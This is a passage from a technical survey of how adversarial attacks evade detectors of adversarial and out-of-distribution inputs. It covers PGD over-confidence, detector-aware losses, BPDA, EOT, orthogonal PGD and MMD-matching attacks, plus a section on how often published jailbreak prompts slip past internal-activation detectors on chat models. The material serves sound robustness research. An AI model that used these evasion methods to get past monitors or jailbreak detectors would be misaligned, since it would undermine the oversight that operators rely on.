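Lorenz and colleagues (2024, revised January 2025) tested 16 post-hoc detectors from the OpenOOD suite, including all four described earlier. They attached the detectors to classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with a hundred classes) and ImageNet.

None of the four attacks used information about the detectors. FGSM and PGD had a budget of 8/255 on the CIFAR images and 4/255 on ImageNet. DeepFool treats the boundary between two classes as flat and looks for the smallest change that crosses it. Masked PGD alters only a randomly placed square, 8 by 8 pixels on CIFAR and 60 by 60 on ImageNet. It can change those pixels by any amount, so the change is visible to a person. Against the ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50, FGSM succeeded 93.33% of the time and the other three attacks at least 98%.

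The table gives AUROC, in per cent, for five of the detectors on ImageNet. Clean images are the normal inputs, and attacked images are the ones the detector should flag. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole from the distance to each class.

| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 4.08 | 70.45 | 60.76 | 22.21 |
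| Energy | 0.12 | 74.42 | 63.79 | 10.64 |
| Nearest neighbour | 55.74 | 68.43 | 58.09 | 48.40 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95 | 52.93 | 49.18 | 89.98 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.23 | 73.33 | 65.11 | 50.99 |

Under PGD, 12 of the 16 detectors scored below 6%. Most of those 12 use the logits or the softmax probabilities. The same 12 scored between about 60% and 74% under FGSM, the weaker attack on the classifier. The Mahalanobis detector, by contrast, was almost perfect under PGD and little better than guessing under FGSM.

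The contrast was smaller on CIFAR-10. Under PGD, AUROC was 39.61% for the energy score and 84.48% for the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis detector still accepted 47.81% of the PGD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of clean ones.

### Why PGD makes the classifier more confident

An AUROC of 0.12% means that in 99.88% of pairs the energy score rated the attacked image as more normal than the clean one. Lorenz and colleagues don't explain these figures, but the loss that PGD maximises suggests a reason. For an image whose correct class is $y$, the usual loss is

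$$J=-\log p(y\mid x)=\log\sum_{j}e^{f_j(x)}-f_y(x)$$

Raising $J$ lowers the correct class's logit and raises the others, especially that of the leading wrong class. Once a wrong class $k$ dominates, $J$ is roughly $f_k-f_y$, which PGD can keep increasing after the label changes. Because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, it keeps taking full-sized steps until it runs out of steps or reaches the edge of the budget.

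Suppose a clean image has logits (6, 3, 0), which give a top probability of 0.95 and an energy score of 6.05. An attack that moves the image to the boundary between the first two classes might change the logits to (4.5, 4.5, 0). The top probability falls to 0.50 and the energy score to 5.20, so the image looks less normal by both scores. If the attack continues until the logits are (2, 14, 0), the top probability exceeds 0.9999 and the energy score is 14. The classifier is then more confident in the wrong answer than it was in the right one, so a detector that uses either score accepts the image.

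This also fits the results for the other attacks. FGSM takes one step and may end anywhere, while DeepFool aims for the boundary, where two classes nearly tie. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 86.85% against DeepFool on CIFAR-10 but only 60.76% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 95.32% of clean images and the ImageNet classifier on 76.19%. A classifier that makes more mistakes is probably unsure about more clean images, so a near-tie stands out less.

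The Mahalanobis detector's success against PGD may have the same cause. The last layer computes the logits from the features as $f=W\phi+b$, with $W$ and $b$ fixed, so a logit well above anything in training requires features well outside their usual range. PGD therefore probably pushes the features past the ordinary examples of the wrong class and away from every class mean. FGSM usually changes the label without moving the features as far.

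The nearest-neighbour result supports this explanation. That detector's rescaling step discards any unusual length in the features, and its AUROC under PGD was only 55.74%. The two detectors also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that length is what matters.

### Why 99.95% is not evidence of robustness

The Mahalanobis detector caught PGD because PGD's loss had no term to keep the features near a class mean, and they moved far away as a side effect of raising the model's confidence in the wrong label. An attacker who knows about the detector can add the squared distance to the loss, as in the joint objective above. This attacker needs only the wrong label, so they can give up the surplus confidence. The figure of 99.95% doesn't measure how much confidence they would have to give up.

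The FGSM result shows that the detector can fail within the same budget, even against a one-step attack that ignores it. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 95% of clean images score at or above the threshold, and every flagged image scores below it. If the detector flags a share $q$ of the attacked images, AUROC must therefore be at least $0.95q$. The AUROC was 0.5293, so $q$ is at most 0.557, and the detector accepts at least 44% of the FGSM images. FGSM fooled the classifier 93.33% of the time. If both figures cover the same images, at least 37% were both misclassified and accepted.

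Testers are usually advised to run PGD because it fools classifiers better than FGSM does, but a tester who ran only PGD would have missed this. An attack's strength against the classifier doesn't determine how hard it is to detect. Someone unaware of the detector may happen to use any of the four attacks, so each detector's worst result is more informative than its best. The relative Mahalanobis score had the highest worst-case AUROC of the 16 detectors on both ImageNet (50.99%) and CIFAR-10 (75.84%).

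Lorenz and colleagues judge all 16 detectors inadequate. They find that the Mahalanobis scores partly detect the attacks, which they attribute to the scores' use of feature covariance. They put detector-aware attacks last in a four-level roadmap for testing and don't consider resistance to them the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. That priority is reasonable if the concern is ordinary attacks on classifiers. But if the attacker knows about the detector, the earlier levels can only reveal failures, and passing them doesn't show that the detector is robust.

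### A benchmark in which the ranking reverses

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, had already found a similar reversal with different attacks. Their benchmark, BROAD, uses ImageNet as the in-distribution data and tests detectors on five kinds of unusual image: new classes, adversarial images, computer-generated images, corrupted images, and photographs that show several known classes. They made the adversarial images with 40-step PGD and with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks. For each image, they kept the result of whichever of the four produced the most confident wrong answer. The budget was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times what Lorenz and colleagues used on ImageNet.

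They made one set of images to fool a ResNet-50 and another to fool a vision transformer, which has a different design, and then tested both networks on both sets. The table gives AUROC in per cent for detectors on the ResNet-50.

| Detector | PGD on this network | AutoAttack on this network | PGD on the other network | AutoAttack on the other network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 18.54 | 84.50 | 59.42 | 76.01 | 59.62 |
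| Mahalanobis, last layer | 88.19 | 74.36 | 46.81 | 66.26 | 68.91 |
| Ensemble of eight scores | 89.19 | 82.88 | 55.28 | 73.48 | 75.21 |

The Mahalanobis detector far outperformed the largest logit under PGD but trailed it by ten points under AutoAttack. The PGD result is also more direct evidence of over-confidence, because in about 81% of pairs the attacked image had a higher top logit than the clean one. Under AutoAttack, the top logit was usually lower than on clean images. Over-confidence therefore depends on the attack, and a detector that relies on it will miss attacks that don't produce it.

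The reversal remains when failed attacks are excluded. Guille-Escuret and colleagues repeated the test using only images that were classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, and compared them with their originals. The largest logit scored 21.99% under PGD and 94.58% under AutoAttack, while the Mahalanobis detector scored 88.45% and 80.97%. The strength of the PGD attack is less clear, because the paper gives the ResNet-50's accuracy under it as 39.3% in one table and 2.2% in another.

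Averaging hides how much these results vary. The largest logit averages 59.62% against adversarial images, slightly better than guessing, but its four results range from 18.54% to 84.50%.

The ensemble, the researchers' own method, fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the scores that eight detectors give to ordinary images, then flags inputs whose combination of scores is unusual. It can therefore flag a score for being too high as well as too low, which helps against PGD. The attacks still ignored the ensemble, and an attacker who knew about it could add its score to the loss.

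Guille-Escuret and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for a particular detector usually go undetected, citing the re-tests by Carlini and Wagner. They still see value in detectors because adversarial images made for one network can fool another, and a detector may catch these images and force the attacker to design a new attack. But the PGD images made for the vision transformer reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy only from about 74% to 68%, and no detector separated them from clean images with an AUROC above 65%.

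### Training on one attack and testing on others

The detectors so far learned only from ordinary images or needed no training. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) instead trained a detector on adversarial images and tested whether it also caught attacks it wasn't trained on. A vision-language model such as CLIP turns images and texts into vectors and measures how similar the vectors are. It can classify an image by comparing it with phrases like "a photo of a ship".

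Their detector compares the image with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. It condenses the similarities into 43 numbers, including how far the similarities depart from the values typical of clean images and how much they change when the image is slightly blurred or shifted. A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked images, turns these numbers into a score. The vision-language model stays unchanged.

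The detector was tested in three ways. In the same-attack test, one attack produced both the training and the test images. In the cross-attack test, the detector was trained on PGD images and tested on images from other attacks. In the detector-aware test, the attack also took the detector into account. The table compares AUROC, in per cent, for one image encoder design, ViT-B/16. CW is an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, and the flow attack bends the image slightly instead of changing its colours.

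| Test | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: CW | CIFAR-10: flow | STL-10: PGD | STL-10: CW | STL-10: flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attack | 98.87 | 99.59 | 99.91 | 98.02 | 98.23 | 99.48 |
| Cross-attack | – | 90.35 | 96.60 | – | 93.40 | 92.30 |
| Detector-aware | 82.4 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 86.0 | 81.4 | 84.1 |

Across all datasets and encoders tested, same-attack AUROC ranged from 91.04% to 99.95% and cross-attack AUROC from 90.13% to 99.81%. The averages against detector-aware attacks were 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, another ten-class photograph collection.

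The detection rate falls by more than the drop in AUROC suggests. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, the same-attack average AUROC of about 99.5% on CIFAR-10 would mean catching roughly 97% of attacked images at a 5% false-alarm rate, and an AUROC of 79.3% would mean catching about 31%. For one result that Vashagh and Razavi-Far report in full, with an AUROC of 98.70%, this approximation gives a detection rate of 93%, close to the reported 92.85%. It may be less accurate once an attacker has optimised against the score.

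The cross-attack test can't predict the detector-aware result, because every attack in it has the same aim. PGD, CW, AutoAttack and the rest all try to change the model's classification, and they differ in how they search and what kinds of change they allow. None of them changes its search when the defender changes the detector. If $\delta_i(x)$ is the change that attack $i$ makes to image $x$, and the detector flags scores $S$ below a threshold $\tau$, a test on $m$ fixed attacks estimates the average detection rate

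$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Pr\big[S(x+\delta_i(x))<\tau\big]$$

To withstand an informed attacker, the detector has to flag every change within the budget that fools the classifier. The relevant quantity is

$$\Pr\big[S(x+\delta)<\tau\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon\text{ that fools the classifier}\big]$$

Averaging over more fixed attacks still doesn't test the detector against an attacker who knows about it. A detector can catch a hundred attacks that leave the same trace and still miss an input from an attacker who searched for one without that trace. The cross-attack results show that the detector learned more than PGD's particular pattern, which matters to a defender who expects known attacks in unknown proportions.

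Vashagh and Razavi-Far give detailed settings for the ordinary attacks but not the loss, number of steps or budget of the detector-aware version. As the worked example showed, a badly weighted loss can make an informed attack fail. A better attack could therefore push the AUROC below 79.3%, but the paper gives no basis for estimating how far.

Under the same protocol, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors averaged between 69% and 74%. The new detector's lead of about ten points may come from better features. It may also come from the attack being harder to optimise, because the detector's score depends on several transformed copies of the image and a chain of further calculations. Vashagh and Razavi-Far conclude that the detector retains "substantial discrimination" under adaptive attack, which is a fair description of its performance against this one attack.

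### A study that declares its attacker

A test without an informed attacker can still be useful if its designers state this limit and draw conclusions that don't depend on such an attacker. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) does this for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to produce content it would otherwise refuse. The detectors in the study look for signs of a jailbreak in the model's internal activity. At least one, MTK, resembles an OOD detector because it flags prompts that produce internal activity unlike that of harmless prompts.

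Tehabsim and colleagues tested four internal detectors on four open chat models from 2023 and 2024, using twelve families of jailbreak. They assumed an attacker who submits published jailbreak prompts, has no access to the detector and does not optimise against it. They excluded adaptive attacks, which they described as a stronger threat.

Their results on false alarms don't depend on what the attacker knows, because they involve only harmless prompts. The researchers set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. MTK's false-alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. A detector that looks accurate in the laboratory may therefore raise too many false alarms to be usable at the same threshold in deployment, even without an attacker.

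The missed attacks set a minimum for how often an informed attacker could evade the detector, because that attacker could submit the same published prompts. With thresholds reset on real users' prompts and a 1% false-alarm target, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families, although average AUROC reached 96.2%. These misses don't measure how much harm would follow, because a prompt that passes the detector may still fail to produce anything useful.

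For one family of prompts on one model, MTK had an AUROC of 94.2% but caught only 11.4% of the prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. At a false-alarm rate of 7.6% it caught all of them, because their scores lay in a narrow band just on the accepted side of the first threshold. The earlier example of an attack that stops once it has passed the detector showed a similar pattern, but here nobody had aimed for it. MTK caught 95.6% of another family on one model at the 5% target false-alarm rate, but that result covers only the prompts as published.

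Tehabsim and colleagues also tested whether a defender could close a known gap in MTK, which compares each prompt with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful examples. They replaced 200 of the harmful examples with ones resembling a family that the detector was missing. On one chat model, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On another model, the same replacement reduced detection of the targeted family from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the rest from 47.2% to 9.5%.

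## Later re-tests of published adversarial-example detectors

A detector's designers usually test it themselves, and they may stop once their own attacks fail. In a re-test, another team obtains a published detector's code or rebuilds the detector from its description, then designs an attack against it. The best-known re-tests appeared between 2017 and 2022. Most covered detectors of adversarially changed ID images, so the attacker's goal was to get an image misclassified without the detector flagging it. Those detectors are now mainly of historical interest, but the testing errors that made them look strong are easy to repeat.

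### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on detecting adversarial images, using MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. Six worked much less well than their designers believed, even against an attack designed without regard to the detector. An attacker with full knowledge defeated all ten.

Metzen and colleagues' detector was a small network that read the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. It caught 99% of the images from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the CW attack, which is stronger but also unaware of the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean images. They found the detector hard to train, so a more careful version might have done somewhat better, but it would hardly have helped against the detector-aware attack. That attack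 succeeded with an average $L_2$ distortion of 0.227, up 34% from 0.169 without the detector, and the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

Gong and colleagues had trained a separate network to tell clean images from attacked ones. On MNIST it caught 98% of CW images. To attack it, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class, "adversarial". If $Z_F(x)_i$ are the classifier's $N$ logits and $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's output, positive for a flagged image, the merged function is

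$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z_F(x)_i & i\le N\\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i=N+1\end{cases}$$

If the logits are (2, 9, 1) and $Z_D=0.5$, the extra class has the highest logit, 13.5. If $Z_D=-0.5$, its logit is 4.5 and $G$ picks the second class, as it would without a detector. An ordinary targeted attack on $G$ therefore has to fool both networks, and the attacker doesn't need to choose a $\lambda$. The attack succeeded every time, and the average distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.31, about 13% (the paper rounds this to 10%).

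The detector closest to the OOD scores described earlier was the kernel-density detector of Feinman and colleagues. It measures how close an image's features $\phi(x)$ are to those of the training images $X_t$ in the predicted class:

$$\text{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(s)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

On CIFAR-10 it failed without any effort from the attacker, because 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical than the images they came from. On MNIST it did catch CW images. The detector-aware attack first found a misclassified image and then reduced the extra loss

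$$\ell_2(x')=\max\big(-\log\text{KDE}(x')-\eta,\;0\big)$$

with $\eta$ set so that the loss reached zero once the image looked more typical than half the training images. The attack worked, but the average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice the changes. Whether this counts as a broken detector depends on the budget. A tester who had fixed the budget somewhere between those two averages would probably have found that the detector stopped many attacks.

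Feinman and colleagues also proposed a detector based on dropout. It runs the classifier on an image about 30 times, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, and flags the image if the output probabilities vary too much. It detected 75% of CW images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner attacked a merged function like $G$, the detector still detected 60% of the images.

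They looked for the reason and found it in the loss. The detector's variance comes from probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude, so no single constant balanced the two parts of the attack. They dropped the variance from the objective altogether. Instead, they drew $K$ fixed versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and added up the ordinary classification losses:

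$$\ell'(x')=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

If every version of the network confidently gives the same wrong answer, the variance is small and the detector accepts the image. An attack that aimed for this succeeded 98% of the time. The average distortion rose to 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 distortion was about five times the undefended level but still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they hadn't completely broken. They would have judged it far more robust if they had tried only the obvious joint loss.

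MNIST also made some detectors look better than they were. One detector used principal component analysis, which expresses an image as a sum of patterns ordered by how much they vary across the training set. Adversarial digits contained unusual amounts of the patterns that hardly vary. Those patterns were mostly made up of the border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST and which attacks change slightly. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference between adversarial and normal images disappeared.

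### Gradient masking and its remedies

The 60% figure came from an attack that couldn't optimise its objective. Gradient masking causes the same failure, because the gradients don't lead the attack to adversarial inputs that do exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from the 2018 machine-learning conference ICLR that were claimed, without proof, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven, including one detector of adversarial images, relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

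The study traces masking to three causes. A defence may include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It may use random numbers, so the gradient from one run is wrong for the next. Or it may chain together so many computations that the gradient becomes almost zero or extremely large.

The remedy for a non-differentiable step is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to a multiple of 16 before the classifier sees the image. A pixel of 100 becomes 96, and so does a pixel of 101, so the derivative is zero and gradient descent has nothing to follow. With BPDA, the attacker runs the real rounding step $g$ on the way forward but, when computing gradients, pretends that it left the image unchanged:

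$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out. If $g$ isn't close to the identity, the attacker substitutes another smooth function that resembles $g$. The forward pass must still use $g$ itself, because using the substitute in both passes made the attack much weaker or useless.

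For randomness, the attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT). Write $f(x;r)$ for the defence's output when it draws the random numbers $r$. At each step the attacker makes $n$ draws of their own and follows the average gradient:

$$\bar g(x)=\frac{\nabla_x f(x;r_1)+\dots+\nabla_x f(x;r_n)}{n}$$

Like the summed loss used against the dropout detector, this favours changes that work for most random draws. When the computation has very many steps in sequence, the attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of another variable whose gradients are more stable.

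Some symptoms suggest gradient masking even when its cause is unclear. A one-step attack may beat a many-step one, random guessing may find adversarial inputs that gradient descent misses, or a larger perturbation budget may not raise the success rate. An attack should also reach 100% success when the budget is unlimited, even against a detector, since the attacker could replace the cat image with an ordinary photograph of a truck that the detector accepts.

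None of these checks is conclusive. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that gradient masking is a matter of degree. If so, a tester can't fully rule it out, and each failed attack leaves some doubt about how much masking contributed to the failure.

### Thirteen defences in 2020

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that designers tested almost none of their defences with attacks tailored to them in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, including five with a detection step, and found every one substantially less robust than claimed.

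The designers' own adaptive tests had failed for several reasons. Some reused an attack built for an earlier defence, ran too few steps, or added up so many loss terms that no search could reduce them all. Tramèr and colleagues single out a deeper problem with using a loss that doesn't measure the attack's success, because the attack can then fail even if the search finds the optimum.

A detector by Roth and colleagues shows how the wrong objective can hide behind the right technique. It adds random noise $\delta$ to the image and compares the logits $z$ before and after. If the predicted class is $y$, the detector flags the image when, for some other class $i$, this sum is too large:

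$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z_i(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big]}_{\text{large if noise changes the answer}}+\underbrace{z_y(x)-z_i(x)}_{\text{large if the model is very confident}}$$

PGD makes the classifier over-confident, so it raises the confidence term. CW stops just past the boundary between classes, where noise easily changes the answer, so it raises the noise term. The detector therefore catches both attacks. Its designers had also tried PGD with EOT, which makes the wrong answer withstand noise but leaves the classifier as over-confident as before.

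An ordinary image lies between these extremes, so Tramèr and colleagues aimed there. They picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and searched for a change that reproduced its logits:

$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert z(x')-z(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attack fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the images with one type of noise and 10% with ten types, compared with the 71.4% its designers had claimed. When the attackers averaged the same loss over the noise, detection fell to 0%.

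A detector by Yin and colleagues was harder to fault, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to withstand their attacks. It has one adversarially trained network per class, and it rejects an image if the network for the predicted class gives a low score. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes. But only the predicted class's network decides whether to accept the image, so if the classifier predicts "truck", raising the ship network's score does not help the attacker. The new attack picked one wrong class, fooled the classifier into predicting it, and raised only that class's score. It then repeated this for every other wrong class.

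At a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of images on which the attack failed fell from 30% to 11%. For a variant that classifies with the detector networks, the share fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without a detector. Running the attack for twice as many steps and from ten starting points lowered the share by only about one more percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues thought these figures were unlikely to fall much further, so this defence kept some of its robustness.

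The re-tests of the remaining detectors also used simpler attacks. Hu and colleagues had tested their detector with an attack that minimized a sum of four losses, two of which needed BPDA. The re-test instead searched along the straight line between the original image and a confidently misclassified one for a point that passed both of the detector's checks. Accuracy and detection on CIFAR-10 both fell to 0%. The original code had also left out the sign function in the PGD step, which weakened the designers' attacks.

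Tramèr and colleagues warn against turning their attacks into a standard test. For any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. They also note that automatic tools such as AutoAttack can't be applied directly to detectors. It is more useful to compare an attack designed with knowledge of the defence to one designed without it. If that knowledge barely improves the attack, the tester has probably designed the informed attack badly.

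### When the two gradients conflict

An attack on a classifier and a detector has two goals, and progress towards one can undo progress towards the other. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "perturbation waste" for using the perturbation budget on a goal that the attack has already reached. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the attack with $\lambda=1$ ended at a squared distance of 0.3, far below the detector's threshold of 9.21, but the classifier's answer was still correct. The best $\lambda$ may also change during the search, in which case no fixed value works throughout.

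The selective attack has no $\lambda$. At each step, it reduces only $L_{\text{cls}}$ if the classifier does not yet give the wrong answer the attacker wants, and only $L_{\text{det}}$ if it does. This avoids wasted effort, but when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, the search can alternate between the losses without making progress.

The orthogonal attack removes the conflicting part of each step. Let $u=\nabla L_{\text{cls}}$ and $v=\nabla L_{\text{det}}$. The attacker moves against the direction

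$$\begin{cases}u-\dfrac{u\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v & \text{if the classifier is not yet fooled}\\[2ex] v-\dfrac{v\cdot u}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u & \text{if it is}\end{cases}$$

The subtraction leaves a direction at right angles to the other gradient, so a small step along it hardly changes the other loss. Suppose the attack in the two-dimensional example has moved the input by (0.5, 0.1) and the classifier is still right. Its logit rises fastest along (1, 3), and the squared distance rises fastest along (1, 20). Removing the (1, 20) component from (1, 3) leaves (0.85, −0.04), so the attack now moves almost entirely along $x_1$, where normal inputs vary most. A step of (0.85, −0.04) still raises the logit by about 0.72. If the two gradients were exactly opposed, the subtraction would leave nothing and the attack would stall.

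Bryniarski and colleagues tried both attacks on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table gives the joint success rate, in per cent, at a 5% false-alarm rate for attacks that had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class. Budgets are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and 0.031 is about 8/255.

| Detector | Original tests | Selective, budget 0.01 | Orthogonal, budget 0.01 | Orthogonal, budget 0.031 |
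|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot (plants weaknesses that attacks will find) | 2 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Dense Layer Analysis (reads activations) | at most 13 | 83 | 37.4 | 100 |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency (compares two classifiers) | at most 9 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 100 |
| Steganalysis (compares neighbouring pixels) | 3 | – | 98.8 | 100 |

Neither attack was always better. On Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, the orthogonal attack's success rate was less than half that of the selective attack. For this reason, Bryniarski and colleagues discourage others from applying their method blindly. In the steganalysis test, they kept the published features but replaced the original set of classifiers with a small neural network. They therefore showed that the features are easy to fool, but the exact published detector might behave differently.

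### Detectors that compare distributions

Some detectors examine a batch of inputs and test whether it comes from the same distribution as normal data. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With a similarity function $k$ that is near 1 for inputs with similar features and near 0 for very different ones, its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

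where $x$ and $x'$ come from one set and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. If both sets have the same distribution, the three averages cancel. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner found that this test, applied to raw pixels, missed even their ordinary attack with batches of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A 2021 detector, SAMMD, applied it to a network's penultimate features and did much better, detecting three standard attacks every time with batches of 50 or fewer.

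Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, made the MMD part of the attack. They alter a whole batch $X_0$ at once, using a set of clean images $X_g$ as a guide:

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\gamma\sum_{i}\text{MMD}_i(X_g,\,X_0+\Delta)+\sum_j L_{\text{cls}}(x_j+\delta_j)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of changes $\delta_j$, and $\text{MMD}_i$ compares the features at layer $i$. The sum over layers is necessary. When they matched only the penultimate features, SAMMD detected 1% of batches of 100, but tests on most earlier layers still detected at least 80%. When they matched every layer on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with a budget of 0.03, the tests detected at most 3% at any layer, and 97% of the images still fooled the classifier.

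The weight $\gamma$, like $\lambda$, sets the balance between the two goals. With $\gamma=1$, every image fooled the classifier, but SAMMD detected 20% of batches of 300. With $\gamma=128$, it detected only 0.3%, but only 58% of the images fooled the classifier. Even at the best setting, $\gamma=32$, the match wasn't perfect. After tuning on 1,000 altered images, SAMMD detected the attack in 78% of tests on another 1,000. Few defenders will have 2,000 inputs that they know come either all from an attacker or all from ordinary users.

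Kaya and colleagues ran the same attack, without adjusting it, on four detectors that judge one image at a time. For the kernel-density detector, the false-positive rate at 95% true positives rose from 40% under PGD to 95%, which is no better than guessing. For the noise-based detector of Roth and colleagues, it rose from 56% to 88%, which is still better than guessing. The logit-matching attack had already reduced that detector's detection rate to zero, which suggests that testing with a general-purpose attack can understate how weak a particular detector is.

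They also tested an OOD detector, ReAct, which caps unusually large penultimate features and then computes the energy score. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN's house numbers as OOD, ReAct had an FPR95 of 19%, compared with 24% for the plain energy score. After the attack altered the house numbers within a budget of 0.01, ReAct's FPR95 rose to 95%. The attack only made the features resemble those of CIFAR-10 images and had no term for ReAct's score. An attack on the score itself might do better.

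### What has followed

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) applies much of this programme to its own detector, which looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. It reports PGD attacks on the classifier and the detector together, with BPDA for a step that would block gradients and three values of $\lambda$. At 5% false alarms, robust accuracy for the detector alone was between 20.72% and 23.39%. Such figures are less impressive than those in older papers but far more informative. *GraphRectify* (2026) also uses detector-aware attacks in its final evaluation, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) calls for attacking each detector directly, checking that the changes stay within the budget, and reporting how often the attack fools the classifier.

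A badly set threshold can make a detector appear to withstand an attacker who knows about it. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a detector based on feature distances that flagged every image from a detector-aware attack, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The researchers had set the threshold on the data they used to fit the detector. On fresh data, the detector also flagged 77% of normal images. With thresholds that gave about 4% false alarms on fresh data, none of the feature-distance detectors in the study withstood an attacker who could compute their gradients.

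Re-testing has spread beyond images, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes similar outcomes for published language-model defences. For image classifiers, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still names adversarial training as the approach that remains effective, though it scales poorly to large models, protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, and lowers accuracy on clean images.

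### How far the results reach

Nobody drew these detectors at random, so ten failures out of ten and thirteen out of thirteen don't give a failure rate for detectors in general. Carlini and Wagner took the earliest ones. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that each illustrated a different idea, and fixed the list before they knew the results. Bryniarski and colleagues wanted recent detectors that were still unbroken. A team that fails to break a detector also has less to publish, so the literature may omit some failed attacks. Even a random sample of thirteen could miss the sound defences. If one defence in five were sound, all thirteen picks would be unsound about 5% of the time.

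A successful attack refutes the specific claim that a detector withstands a given attack budget, but not necessarily the idea behind the detector. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they defeated may improve robustness in another form, and the detector by Yin and colleagues retained some robustness. One working attack is enough to refute the claim, provided it targets a faithful implementation of the detector. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study came without code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them. Later teams mostly had the original code, and the researchers behind twelve of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study confirmed the results.

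The attackers in these re-tests were unusually skilled, and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote four of the five main studies. Their success rates therefore don't predict how often an average attacker would succeed, but they are relevant to a defender who must assume a capable attacker.

These studies provide less evidence about OOD detectors. The kernel-density detector uses feature distances much as the nearest-neighbour score does, but its attacker started from ID images and had to get them misclassified as well as accepted. Only Kaya and colleagues altered OOD inputs to get them past an OOD detector, and they did so for one detector and one pair of datasets.

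## Attacks on the score of standard out-of-distribution detectors

An attacker who wants an OOD input accepted has a simpler task than one who wants a hidden misclassification. Because the input has no correct label, they only have to raise the detector's normality score $S$ past its threshold:

$$\max_{\delta}\;S(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon$$

This is the joint objective without its classification loss, so the attacker has no $\lambda$ to choose and no second gradient that can misdirect the search.

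### How much the attacker may change

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, give two reasons to limit how much an attack changes the starting image, even when no label has to stay correct. The image may have content that the attacker needs to keep. For example, someone who wants a content filter to block a harmless picture gains nothing by turning it into an offensive one. A limit also lets testers measure how close to an arbitrary starting point they can find an input that fools the model.

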